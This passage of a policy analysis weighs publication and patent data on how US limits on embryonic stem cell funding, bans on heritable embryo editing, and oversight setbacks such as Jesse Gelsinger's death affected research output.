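The policy may still have done harm even though the American share held steady. An American group made the first lines, and without the policy the United States might have had half the field, much as it had 47 percent of early RNA interference papers in Moon and Cho's data. There were too few papers before the policy for a reliable before-and-after comparison. Moon and Cho found just 14 American hESC papers from 1998 through 2001. By their figures, the American share of hESC research rose from 22 percent in those years to 31 percent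 in 2006–2008, while the American share of RNA interference research fell from 47 to 34 percent. Taken literally, this would mean that withholding federal money greatly helped American hESC research, but the early count is too small to support that conclusion.

Both sets of results fit best with a real but temporary loss. Even a lasting national loss would have been small, because the exposed share of research was so low. In Vakili's data, hESC papers made up about 3 percent of American stem cell papers. If American hESC output had stayed 40 percent below what it would have been without the limits for all 12 years, the country would have lost roughly 2 percent of its stem cell papers. Some of the affected scientists would have published on other cells instead, which would have reduced the loss. The missing papers could still have been unusually valuable, which a count of papers would not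 show.

### Making new lines

The policy might have done more damage to *derivation*, the making of new lines, than to research that used existing ones. Moon and Cho sorted their 993 articles by subject to find out. Their results for the United States were:

| | 1998–2001 | 2002–2005 | 2006–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of derivation research | 25% | 14% | 27% |
| Number of American derivation papers | 2 | 5 | 30 |
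| Share of research on turning hESCs into other cells | 25% | 32% | 33% |

Derivation is the only subject in which the American share fell. The United States had five derivation papers in the middle period, about six fewer than it would have had at its overall share of hESC research. Moon and Cho calculated that chance alone would produce a share that low only 2 percent of the time. That figure overstates the certainty, because they credited each joint paper to every country involved and then treated those credits as independent.

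The 1996 law had already barred federal money for deriving stem cell lines, so the 2001 policy was not the only obstacle. The 2001 policy made new lines less useful because nobody could study them with a federal grant, and laboratories would have had less reason to make them. This is a plausible cause of the dip, but the evidence is thin.

Moon and Cho argue that Americans got around the limits by working with scientists in more permissive countries. Four of the five American derivation papers from 2002–2005 had foreign co-authors, as did 20 of the 30 in the next three years. But both American derivation papers from before 2002 and eight of the other 12 American hESC papers from that period also had foreign co-authors. The field had begun as a small international network, in which Thomson worked with Israeli colleagues.

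Vakili and colleagues also see foreign partnerships as a possible hedge against the policy. From 2002 to 2010, American hESC scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in other fields. But permissive countries produced about five times as much hESC research as restrictive ones, so Americans would have worked mostly with partners there even if they had chosen them without considering their countries' laws. Foreign partners surely helped some American laboratories, but the ratio isn't evidence that Americans sought them out to avoid the limits.

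New lines may also have mattered less than critics of the policy expected. According to *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines*, the vast majority of hESC studies, in the United States and elsewhere, used only a few lines, especially those Thomson's group made in 1998. This continued even after several states had started programs to support more varied research and Obama had lifted the federal limits. Familiar lines have an advantage because scientists can compare their results with other groups' work. Years of federal limits may have helped make the old lines familiar, although Löser and colleagues found that scientists preferred them whatever their country's policy.

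### What the repeal changed

If the limits were still holding American science back in 2008, the American share of hESC papers should have risen once Obama lifted them. By 2011 it had not risen, and stood at 40.7 percent in Löser's count. This is some evidence that little of the loss remained, but the test is imperfect because the new policy started badly.

NIH approved the first new lines in December 2009. That month it also restricted 27 lines from Harvard to research on type 1 diabetes, because the embryo donors' consent forms mentioned only that disease. Owen-Smith and colleagues interviewed a young scientist who had used state money to study nerve cells from one of these lines. She had expected to continue with federal grants, but the rules on consent, rather than any objection to using embryos, made that difficult, and she was thinking of leaving the field.

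A federal judge then blocked all government funding for hESC research in August 2010, after a lawsuit by several plaintiffs, including two scientists who worked on adult stem cells. An appeals court suspended the order and overturned it the following April. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case, according to JD Supra. A survey in *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research (2011)* found that the lawsuit had also hurt scientists who did not work with hESCs.

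### Countries with stricter laws

Some governments went further than withholding money. Austria, Ireland and Italy did not permit research even on existing lines, according to Furman and colleagues, while Germany permitted it but prohibited making new ones. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries as constrained and 34 as flexible, with the United States in a category of its own. These are the shares of papers for each group and for some of the larger countries:

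| | Policy | hESC | Other stem cell research, 1999–2010 | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal limits | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| All flexible countries | Flexible | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| All constrained countries | Constrained | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Israel | Flexible | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Singapore | Flexible | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| China | Flexible | 6% | 11% | 13% |
| Germany | Constrained | 4% | 8% | 7% |
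| Japan | Constrained | 4% | 9% | 10% |

The constrained countries would have published more than twice as many hESC papers if they had done as well in this field as in the other two. This shortfall is much larger than any lasting American loss, which would be expected if finding other funding is easier than getting around a prohibition.

Differences in law can't explain every result in the table. China had a flexible policy, yet its share of hESC papers was only about half its share in the other fields, a ratio similar to Germany's. The Scientist's *Policies stymie stem cell progress* describes an earlier comparison by the policy researcher Aaron Levine, in which China, Britain, Israel and Singapore all did better than their RNA interference output would predict. A country's ranking evidently depends on the years studied and the counting method.

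Israel and Singapore already had some of the few laboratories that could grow hESCs when governments were writing their rules. A country with a head start has a reason to keep its law permissive, so early success may lead to a permissive law as well as result from one. Permissive governments also put more money into the field. Where many people object to destroying embryos, scientists may share that objection and choose other work even if hESC research is legal.

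Researchers disagree about which countries were restrictive. Vakili and colleagues class Japan as constrained, while Moon and Cho class it as permissive. Even without Japan, the constrained countries had a smaller share of hESC papers (7 percent) than of other stem cell papers (19 percent) or RNA interference papers (15 percent). Löser and colleagues point out that German hESC output grew between 2007 and 2011 under one of the world's strictest laws, but German scientists might have published still more under a looser one.

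A better test would follow several countries as they changed their laws. Furman and colleagues looked for such changes abroad but found none that were sudden enough and affected enough scientists. Without such a test, it is reasonable to believe that prohibitions reduced national output in this field, but not that they account for the whole gap.

### Who paid instead

California made the largest attempt to replace the missing federal money. In 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71, which provided $3 billion over ten years for stem cell research. The state's new agency still attached legally binding ethical standards to the grants, as Lomax, Hall and Lo (2007) describe in *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research*.

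By 2007, American states were providing $250 million a year for hESC research, according to Vakili and colleagues. NIH spent $88 million on it in 2008. Furman and colleagues write that only a limited part of the approved state money had been awarded as research grants by 2007, so the $250 million may include money that laboratories had not yet received.

State grants can't have started the American recovery, because it began in 2004 in Furman's estimates and no state funded research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005. Private money better explains the early years. Furman and colleagues judge from public pledges and company spending that private funding roughly matched federal funding after the policy began.

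State funding seems to have raised output later. Vakili and colleagues compared five states that began funding in 2005 or 2006, two that began in 2007 or 2008, and the rest, which never did. Output in the three groups followed similar trends until about 2007, then rose sharply in the early-funding states and fell in those that never funded the research. The similar trends beforehand make it likely that the money itself had an effect, even though the states that provided it already had strong universities. California ended up with 30 percent of American hESC papers and Massachusetts with 12 percent.

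The national gain was smaller than California's because some of California's gain was a loss to other states. California also replaced federal grants with money it could otherwise have spent on cancer research or schools, and a count of hESC papers does not include that cost.

Companies made up for some of the loss too. Geron published 47 of the citing articles in Furman's data after 2001, more than all but four other American institutions. Levine, as summarized by Moon and Cho, thought the limits had pushed scientists into companies, where they had less reason to publish. If so, counts of papers overstate the loss of research. They still correctly record a loss to other scientists, who can't build on results that a company keeps secret. Companies may also depend on public research, and the more they do, the less they can replace it with research they fund themselves. Huang and Jong (2014)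 used the federal limits to study that dependence in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*.

### Scientists who left, or considered it

The best-known departure was Roger Pedersen's move from the University of California, San Francisco, to Cambridge. According to The Daily Northwestern's *Stem cell scientists may look overseas* (2002), he attributed the move to a political climate increasingly unfriendly to his embryo research. He announced it in June 2001, two months before Bush's policy, so the policy itself can't have caused it, though uncertainty about what Bush would decide may have.

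Levine surveyed American scientists to find out whether others were likely to follow. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes his results. Scientists who led stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as their counterparts in less contentious fields to have received a job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 12 percent had received both a foreign and a domestic offer. California accounted for 34 percent of the offers to stem cell scientists, compared with 11 percent of those to other biomedical researchers.

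These figures probably exaggerate the danger of a brain drain. BioEdge's *Are stem cell scientists migrating* notes that there were too few foreign offers to draw firm conclusions, and that scientists who receive offers don't always move. Universities also compete for scientists in any fashionable new field, whatever the law. The addresses on scientists' papers show that moves abroad by American hESC scientists rose in 2003, by too little to rule out chance, and soon fell back.

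*State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists (2012)* found that a permissive state policy strongly predicted where stem cell scientists preferred to work, at least in the field's early years. An American scientist with doubts about federal policy could move to California more easily than to Britain, and the United States would lose no research output. China also had permissive laws, but *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that its appeal to scientists in the United States was largely limited to those of Chinese origin.

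### Stem cells without embryos

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells. In late 2007 his group and Thomson's in Wisconsin each reported doing the same with human cells. Scientists can make these *induced pluripotent stem cells* (iPS cells) from a piece of skin, without destroying an embryo. If limits on hESC research helped bring about this discovery, they may have helped science more than they hurt it.

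Japan is weak evidence for that idea because there is disagreement over whether its policy was restrictive. The American evidence is a little better. Christopher Scott, a Stanford researcher, says in Stanford Medicine's *Policies aimed at curtailing embryonic stem cell research would also hurt iPS* (2011) that scientists were choosing cells based on which qualified for federal funding and which they could get quickly. Owen-Smith and colleagues, including Scott, suggest that the wish to work without restrictions may have sped up the development of iPS cells.

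The pattern across countries loosely fits this explanation. Löser and colleagues found that Sweden, Singapore, Israel and South Korea, which had done a lot of hESC research under permissive laws, played no major part in iPS research by the end of 2011. American groups published two thirds of iPS papers in 2008 and about half in 2011. Scientists with free access to embryonic cells may have felt less need for a substitute. But the four countries are also much smaller than the United States, and a laboratory that has spent years mastering one type of cell has good reason to keep using it.

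Scientists would have wanted iPS cells whatever the law, because the cells carry the genes of the person they came from. A scientist can make them from a patient's skin and use them to study that patient's disease in the laboratory. Thomson pursued the new method even though his own hESC lines were eligible for federal money, which gave him less reason than almost anyone to escape Bush's policy.

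The discovery of iPS cells also relied on skills and protocols from hESC research, according to Owen-Smith and colleagues. Of the 512 human iPS papers in Löser's count, 392 also used hESCs, and more than half of those 392 used them only as a standard for checking the iPS cells. A worldwide ban on hESC research would probably have delayed the development of iPS cells, whatever its effect on demand for them.

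Limits on federal funding may well have hastened the spread of iPS cells once the method existed. The case that the limits caused the discovery is much weaker. It would require evidence that scientists under restrictions took up this kind of research earlier, or in greater numbers, than similar scientists without them, and no study appears to provide it.

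## What bans on editing human embryos have cost

The law usually forbids starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, whoever pays for it. This is stricter than the United States' limits on federal money for stem cell research, which let scientists turn to charities, companies and state governments. So far, the bans on these pregnancies don't seem to have slowed science much in any country. The technique isn't yet safe enough to use, laboratories in the leading countries are still allowed to study edited embryos, and doctors can already treat some diseases by editing patients' own cells. But no country openly allows these pregnancies, so nobody can measure how much research the bans have prevented.

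### Three kinds of editing

*Somatic editing* changes cells in a patient's body, such as blood cells, and the patient's children don't inherit the change. *Germline editing* changes embryos, eggs or sperm. Many writers use that term whether or not a pregnancy follows, but Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, reserve it for work that stays in the laboratory. They use *heritable editing* for transferring an edited embryo to a uterus, which could produce a child who passes the change on. The laboratory procedure may be the same in both cases, but the law treats them very differently:

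| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a patient's body cells | Legal with FDA permission | Legal with the drug regulator's permission | Legal with the drug regulator's permission; a hospital's is enough for some academic trials |
| Editing embryos in the laboratory | Legal in most states, but without federal money | Legal with a license, for up to 14 days | Legal for up to 14 days |
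| Starting a pregnancy | Impossible to do legally, because the FDA may not consider an application | Illegal | A crime under a 2020 law |

The United States restricts human embryo editing through two budget clauses. The Dickey-Wicker amendment, which kept federal grants from paying for new stem cell lines, also keeps them from paying for embryo editing. The second clause, which Congress added in December 2015 and has kept renewing, bars the FDA from spending money to consider any trial that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic change. The law treats an application for such a trial as never received. No trial can start without an investigational new drug application, so the clause works as a ban. Congress could lift it by leaving the clause out of the next budget.

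In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses each research project that uses embryos. It issued its first license for editing them in 2016, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Regulators give UK scientists green light to genetically modify human embryos* (2016). China's main public science fund refuses to pay for heritable editing and checks laboratory projects on embryos for compliance.

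Zou and colleagues summarize a 2020 survey of policies in 96 countries. Eleven countries allowed laboratory editing of embryos, 19 prohibited it and 56 had no clear policy. Seventy countries prohibited heritable editing and none allowed it. Some countries prohibit research on human embryos more generally, including Austria, Germany, Italy and Poland (Niemiec and Howard, 2020, *Ethical issues related to research on genome editing in human embryos*).

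### He Jiankui and the Chinese law

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and He Jiankui had tried to make the children resistant to infection by disabling CCR5, a gene that the virus usually needs to get into cells. Doctors already had other ways to keep the father from infecting his children, so the girls had little to gain from the experiment. Niemiec and Howard add that He Jiankui did not obtain ethical approval or ensure that the parents gave adequate consent. A third edited child was born later (Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2023, *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*).

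In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally. He left prison in 2022 and soon opened a new laboratory in Beijing.

Chinese guidelines had prohibited this kind of experiment since 2003, but they were weak, mainly because nobody enforced them. They set no specific penalty, and ethics committees had little supervision. Prosecutors in the case had to rely on a law against unlicensed medical practice.

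The government then put the ban into law. In May 2020, a new article in the Civil Code covered research on human genes and embryos. That December, an amendment to the Criminal Law made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years. China also set up a national ethics committee for science and technology, and in 2023 it extended ethics review to more kinds of research. Under guidelines from July 2024, any clinical research on heritable editing is "irresponsible and not allowed" for now. But Zou and colleagues find the guidelines more supportive of innovation than earlier policies, because they describe conditions under which China could consider such research later.

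The experiment gave China no scientific lead. He Jiankui never published the results in a journal, and his edits did not reproduce the natural variant of CCR5 that protects some people from HIV. Chinese publications increased in ethics and law instead. China's largest database of academic articles had fewer than ten on the ethics and regulation of human genome editing in 2015 and 205 in 2019.

### Who edits embryos in the laboratory

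Chinese scientists took an early lead in laboratory work. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University reported the first edited human embryos. Fertility clinics had discarded the embryos because they had an extra set of chromosomes and could not develop into a baby. Niemiec and Howard list 11 laboratory studies published from 2015 through 2019. Chinese groups led nine, a British group led one, and an American group led one with partners in China and South Korea.

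Differences in law don't explain this lead well, since all three countries allowed scientists to edit embryos in the laboratory. Many Western scientists held back voluntarily. Jennifer Doudna, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, argued at the time that editing the human germline would do more harm than good. American laboratories also had to work without federal grants. Moral caution and a lack of public money may have slowed American research on edited embryos, but the ban on using them to start pregnancies did not prevent that research.

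Some of the Chinese experiments were less ethically daring than the American-led study published in 2017. Five of the nine Chinese experiments used only embryos that could not have developed normally, while the American-led study created more than 100 embryos specifically for research and paid egg donors $5,000 each. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on biomedicine, forbids creating embryos for research, but American law allowed it as long as no federal money was involved.

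China's early lead also did not stop other countries from doing important work later. In June 2026, Bower, Orsi and colleagues switched off a single gene, NANOG, in human embryos (*Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*). They used *base editing*, a gentler form of CRISPR that changes one letter of DNA instead of cutting through both strands. Chinese groups had tried base editing in human embryos by 2017, but this was the first study to use it to find out what a gene does in them. Embryos without NANOG could not form the cells that become the body, but could still form those that become the placenta and yolk sac. In mice, losing the gene damages the yolk sac as well, so experiments on mice alone would have given a misleading answer.

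The team worked under an HFEA license and destroyed the embryos within six and a half days of fertilization. Wellcome, a British charity, provided most of the money, and the government's Medical Research Council provided some, according to the University of Cambridge. Britain's strict licensing and ban on pregnancies from edited embryos didn't prevent this study or keep it from getting public funding.

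No study appears to compare countries' output of embryo-editing papers over the whole period. The closest is *The evolving landscape of gene editing therapies for human genetic diseases*, which counts 488 papers from the United States and 253 from China on treating genetic disease by gene editing. China's output grew by about 32 percent a year from 2015 to 2020, the fastest of any country, but its papers received fewer citations on average. These figures are weak evidence about embryo research, because most gene-editing treatments involve body cells rather than embryos.

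Bollyky told Congress that China's ethics system had "reportedly permitted" animal and gene-editing experiments that were off-limits in the West. He gave no figures and did not name an embryo experiment. Laboratory editing of embryos was legal in Britain and most American states, so China's lead in that work is poor evidence for his claim.

### No country without the ban

Researchers can't estimate the effects of banning pregnancies from edited embryos by comparing similar countries with and without a ban, because no country has tried allowing heritable editing. They can't compare the years before and after a ban either, because Britain's law dates from 1990 and China's guidelines from 2003, long before scientists could edit embryos with CRISPR.

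Countries without a clear rule give scientists little opportunity to edit embryos. Many have no laboratory that could do the work, and a scientist can't assume that a government will permit whatever it hasn't prohibited. Russia had no clear policy when the biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, and he never obtained permission. South African guidelines from 2024 were more encouraging than those elsewhere, but Zou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no country had officially endorsed a clinical trial.

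Laboratory results show what doctors could have done if the law had let them. Kathy Niakan's team, then at the Francis Crick Institute in London, used ordinary CRISPR to delete a gene and found major unintended changes in about half of the edited embryos. One gene-editing expert called the result a "restraining order," according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Scientists Edited Human Embryos in the Lab, and It Was a Disaster*.

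Base editing causes less damage but isn't safe yet. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) describes a study that Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University published in September. In some experiments, every cell of the embryo carried the intended change, and development looked normal. But the editor sometimes deleted large pieces of chromosomes, and it made extra changes in only some cells. This variation between cells, called *mosaicism*, makes it hard to check an embryo before a pregnancy, because the few cells a doctor can remove for testing may differ from the rest. Embryos also stopped developing when they contained high levels of the genetic instructions for some editors. Egli concluded that doctors cannot currently use the method safely.

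A careful doctor would therefore have had no good reason to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo by late 2026, even where it was legal. On this evidence, the bans have mostly prevented premature experiments.

The bans may have helped keep the technique unsafe, which would weaken this argument. A company has little reason to spend years perfecting a treatment it isn't allowed to sell. If heritable editing had been legal, investors might have put money into embryo research soon after 2015, and scientists might have solved some of these problems by now. But they might have hit the same obstacles, since a base editor has to damage DNA to change it.

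Few couples would need embryo editing to avoid a serious genetic disease. Most can already use in vitro fertilization (IVF) to create several embryos and choose one that tests free of the disease. That doesn't work if every embryo will be affected, for example when both parents have cystic fibrosis. Niemiec and Howard cite an estimate that the United States has only one couple of reproductive age in that position at any given time. The medical loss from bans would be much larger if editing could safely lower the risk of common illnesses such as heart disease, but that use is further off and more controversial.

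The effect on a country's total research output must also be small. Scientists had published more than 14,000 CRISPR papers by 2019, according to a report that year in Science. The 11 embryo studies were less than a tenth of a percent of that total. If the bans had prevented ten times as many, the missing papers would still be less than 1 percent. A count of papers can't show whether one of the missing studies would have led to an important treatment.

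### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondrial donation comes closest to allowing a comparison, because Britain permits it and the United States does not. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have their own small set of genes, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe or fatal disease. To prevent this, doctors move the chromosomes from the mother's egg, before or after fertilization, into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and has had its own chromosomes removed. The procedure doesn't edit genes, but a daughter born from it will pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children. Niemiec and Howard note that some people consider the procedure the first germline modification to reach the clinic.

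Britain legalized the procedure in 2015. The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and decides each patient's case separately. In July 2025, the Newcastle team reported that seven women had given birth to eight babies. All were healthy at birth, and tests found either no faulty mitochondrial DNA or low levels of it.

The United States could have been a serious competitor. In 2009, scientists in Oregon showed that a version of the method worked in monkeys. The FDA asked the National Academies whether trials in people would be ethical, and in February 2016 their committee said yes, under strict conditions. One condition was that doctors would at first transfer only male embryos, because men don't pass on their mitochondria. But less than two months earlier, Congress had passed the budget clause that stops the FDA from considering embryos with heritable changes, so the FDA could not act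 on the committee's advice.

A ban clearly deprived the United States of a chance to lead in mitochondrial donation. American scientists had the expertise, and an expert committee had judged the technique ethically acceptable. Some of the work went abroad. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, reported the birth of a boy after mitochondrial donation. His team had made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. The FDA later told him to stop marketing the technique. A licensed program that followed its patients would have been much better than a single birth abroad.

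The loss was still small, measured by research output or patients treated. Ten years after legalization, Britain had eight reported births, though these matter a great deal to the families. Britain also had a strong research group in Newcastle before it changed the law, just as Israel and Singapore had stem cell laboratories before they wrote their rules, so the law was not the only reason for Britain's lead.

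Britain's decision to go ahead also has critics. Niemiec and Howard quote one who accuses the HFEA of having disregarded "numerous substantial barriers" to safety and effectiveness. Eight healthy newborns are encouraging, but they are too few and too young to show whether the procedure is safe and effective. Embryo editing would probably be harder to introduce safely, because it changes the main set of genes and can damage them in unpredictable places.

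### Treatments that edit body cells

Somatic editing advanced quickly while heritable editing remained illegal. On December 8, 2023, the FDA approved its first CRISPR therapy, Casgevy, for sickle cell disease. Scientists had developed CRISPR as an editing tool only 11 years earlier.

China had started testing CRISPR in patients sooner. In 2016, doctors at West China Hospital in Sichuan gave lung cancer patients immune cells in which they had disabled a gene. By 2019, China had launched far more CRISPR trials than any other country, according to Science. Zou and colleagues count more than 80 such trials worldwide in an American registry by 2023, more than 20 of them in mainland China. Looser rules for academic trials may have helped China start early, but those rules concerned treatments for existing patients. China prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos throughout this period.

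Some of these treatments could reduce the need for heritable editing. The Columbia team edited three genes in embryos, one that affects cholesterol and two involved in blood disorders such as sickle cell disease. Casgevy already treats sickle cell disease by editing a patient's blood-forming cells. USC's *Build-A-Baby* describes an early trial of somatic editing for cholesterol in which LDL, the harmful kind, fell by about half within two weeks and stayed down for at least 60 days.

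Egli points out that editing an embryo would be far more efficient than somatic editing, because doctors could correct a mutation before it spread to billions of cells and caused disease. Somatic editing also comes too late for a condition that does its damage before birth. Somatic treatments have progressed despite the bans on edited pregnancies, so the bans didn't stop gene editing as a whole, but it is unclear from this whether the field would have moved faster without them.

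### Companies that want to edit embryos

At least three American startups have considered offering heritable editing. Bootstrap Bio, a California company, was raising money in 2025 for work meant to eliminate inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). Undark (2026) also names Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan's co-founder, Cathy Tie, said the company closed in March 2026 because of "co-founder conflict."

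Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, the same month. The company says it will work only in the United States, under independent IRB oversight, and focus on severe inherited diseases. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the company hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Tie had told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do this work openly. Some observers also told NPR that the American ban could change because the Trump administration supports deregulation and IVF.

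Tie also has a more immediate legal plan, which is to use state "Right to Try" laws, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. The Center, which opposes heritable editing, says she also wants to offer mitochondrial replacement. Right to Try laws let some patients take treatments that the FDA hasn't approved, usually after a first safety trial. The plan looks weak because embryo editing has had no such trial and a state law can't override a federal ban.

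Supporters of heritable editing argue mainly that it could give some couples their only chance of a healthy child genetically related to both of them. Another argument concerns the national interest. Zou and colleagues cite Michael Morrison, an Oxford researcher, who warns that gene-editing rules that are too strict could hold back a country's biotechnology industry and make it less competitive. This could happen if the technique works and another country allows it first, but evidence that it has happened yet is hard to find.

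In May 2025 three gene therapy organizations called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) gave their reasons: too little evidence of safety, few medical uses as other treatments improve, and no global agreement on the ethics. The three organizations repeated the call in November, after news reports about the companies. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, also wants a temporary moratorium, because the science is moving so quickly.

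Opponents also object that an edited child would be part of a lifelong experiment without having agreed to it, and that doctors might need decades to learn the results. Better technology wouldn't remove this objection. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, also raise the danger of eugenics.

The organizations behind the moratorium have an interest in it because their members include companies that develop somatic treatments. A disaster with edited babies could damage those companies' reputations, and successful embryo editing could leave them with fewer future patients. Their safety argument is still sound, because the Columbia results support it. The ten-year length is harder to justify, since nobody knows how long making the technique safe will take or whether countries will ever agree on the ethics.

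A moratorium would change little in the United States as long as Congress keeps renewing the budget clause. It would matter more in a country with no law on heritable editing, where a company might otherwise open a clinic.

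## How oversight can prevent setbacks

Ethics rules can delay or prevent research, which is the loss critics count, but they can also save research by preventing a disaster. When an experiment kills a volunteer or turns out to be fraudulent, regulators may halt similar studies, patients may refuse to take part and investors may put their money elsewhere. The field then does less work for years, so a country with careful oversight could end up ahead even though each study took longer. All of these setbacks have happened, most clearly in gene therapy, but the measured loss there was smaller than popular accounts suggest, and better ethics review could have prevented only part of it.

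### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy puts working genes into a patient's cells, often using a modified virus, called a *vector*, to carry them. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited liver disease when he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He died on September 17, 1999, four days after researchers infused the vector into his liver.

During earlier testing, two monkeys had developed fatal liver damage similar to Gelsinger's, according to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*. *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004* (Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues, 2004) nevertheless calls his immune reaction totally unexpected. According to IFP, the researchers had not fully informed Gelsinger of the known risks, had departed from the trial plan and had failed to report side effects properly. The trial's leader, James Wilson, had a large financial interest in a company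 that stood to benefit, and the university had waived parts of its policy on such conflicts.

The FDA suspended all eight of the Penn institute's gene therapy trials on January 21, 2000, Halim reported in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*. A second setback followed in France, where doctors had successfully treated children with a severe immune deficiency. By the end of 2002, two of the ten children had developed a leukemia-like illness because the vector had inserted itself near a gene that can cause cancer. In January 2003 the FDA halted every trial that used this type of vector in blood stem cells, then eased the halt in April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*.

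The headline of Live Science's *Science history* says that Gelsinger's death "stalled the field for a decade." Edelstein and colleagues' count of newly approved trials worldwide gives only partial support:

| 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 79 | 64 | 113 | 94 | 96 | 76 | 53 |

Approvals fell by 17 percent in the year after the death, from an exceptional high in 1999. The average for 2000–2002 was still 37 percent higher than for 1996–1998. In Britain the number of trials tripled in 2000, according to Clinica's *GTAC (Gene Therapy Advisory Committee) reports state of UK gene therapy R&D*. The steepest worldwide fall came in 2003, after the leukemia cases, but it was exaggerated because the team compiled its list in January 2004, before it had heard of every trial from the previous year. A 2007 update of the same database shows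 a much smaller fall.

### Who left the field

Patents give a better measure of the loss. Kapoor and Klueter (2020), in *Progress and setbacks*, counted gene therapy patents from more than a thousand companies, universities and public institutes. They compared each organization's patenting in 2003–2005 with its own record in 1998–2002, after adjusting for its recent patenting and its country's wealth. These are the changes their estimates imply:

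| Type of organization | Change in gene therapy patenting |
|---|---|
| All | −11% |
| Universities and other public research bodies | +15% |
| Drug companies founded before 1976 | −23% |
| Newer biotechnology companies | −29% |
| Companies listed on a stock market | −30% |
| Privately financed companies | −6% (not significant) |

Companies answerable to shareholders left fastest, and public researchers did more of the research. A similar substitution followed the American limits on stem cell funding, but in this case public money filled a gap left by private money.

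A setback can also change a country's position. Patenting fell to about 75 percent of its earlier rate in countries where investors can move money easily, such as the United States and Britain, but rose by about 10 percent in countries where money moves less freely, such as Japan and France. American organizations cut back more than others even after Kapoor and Klueter allowed for this difference.

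The dot-com crash happened in the same years and could have caused the decline. To check, Kapoor and Klueter looked at monoclonal antibodies, another new type of drug that depended on the same investors. Antibody patenting did not fall. They estimate that it rose by about 12 percent, though the rise could be due to chance. If gene therapy would otherwise have grown at that rate, the setbacks left it about 20 percent smaller than it would have been.

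Antibodies had also suffered a setback around 1990, when 15 of 16 major candidates failed in trials, mostly because they did not work well enough. Antibody patenting then fell by 24 percent, more than twice the unadjusted fall in gene therapy. Investors evidently pull out after disappointing results as readily as after scandals, and an ethics board can't prevent setbacks caused by ineffective drugs.

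Disappointing results probably explain much of gene therapy's lost decade too. Steinbrook's textbook chapter on the Gelsinger case quotes a 1995 NIH review that found "significant problems" in "all basic aspects of gene therapy." Wilson told Scientific American that the field's fall from favor was inevitable. He has an obvious reason to think so, but the timing of the recovery supports him. Safer vectors were available from 2007, according to *20 Years of Legislation*, and investors returned from about 2012. They put in almost $6 billion in the 18 months to July 2015, and most of the experts BioCentury polled credited better vectors with laying the groundwork.

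Oversight could have prevented some of these setbacks. If someone had enforced the existing rules on consent and on reporting side effects, Gelsinger might not have enrolled, or the trial might have stopped before he was treated. In the leukemia cases, by contrast, scientists knew that a vector might insert itself in a dangerous place, but this had never happened in a patient, and the children's alternative was an imperfect bone marrow transplant. A board strict enough to forbid that trial would have prevented one of the field's first successes.

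### When the government shut down whole universities

Gelsinger died during a wider crackdown. In June 1998 the HHS inspector general warned that ethics boards could no longer cope with their work. The Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), OHRP's predecessor, had investigated one institution on site in the previous 14 months. It visited ten in the next 22 months and made seven institutions suspend some or all of their federally funded research on people, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000).

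The suspension at Duke University Medical Center attracted the most attention. OPRR objected that two of Duke's grant officials sat on the ethics board, that the board did not properly monitor ongoing studies, and that one board was not enough for so much research. It rejected two plans to fix these problems before suspending the research on May 10, 1999, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999). OPRR lifted the suspension four days later. Most of Duke's 2,000 projects could resume, but 274 had to wait for the board to review them again (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Rescinds Suspension of Research at Duke*).

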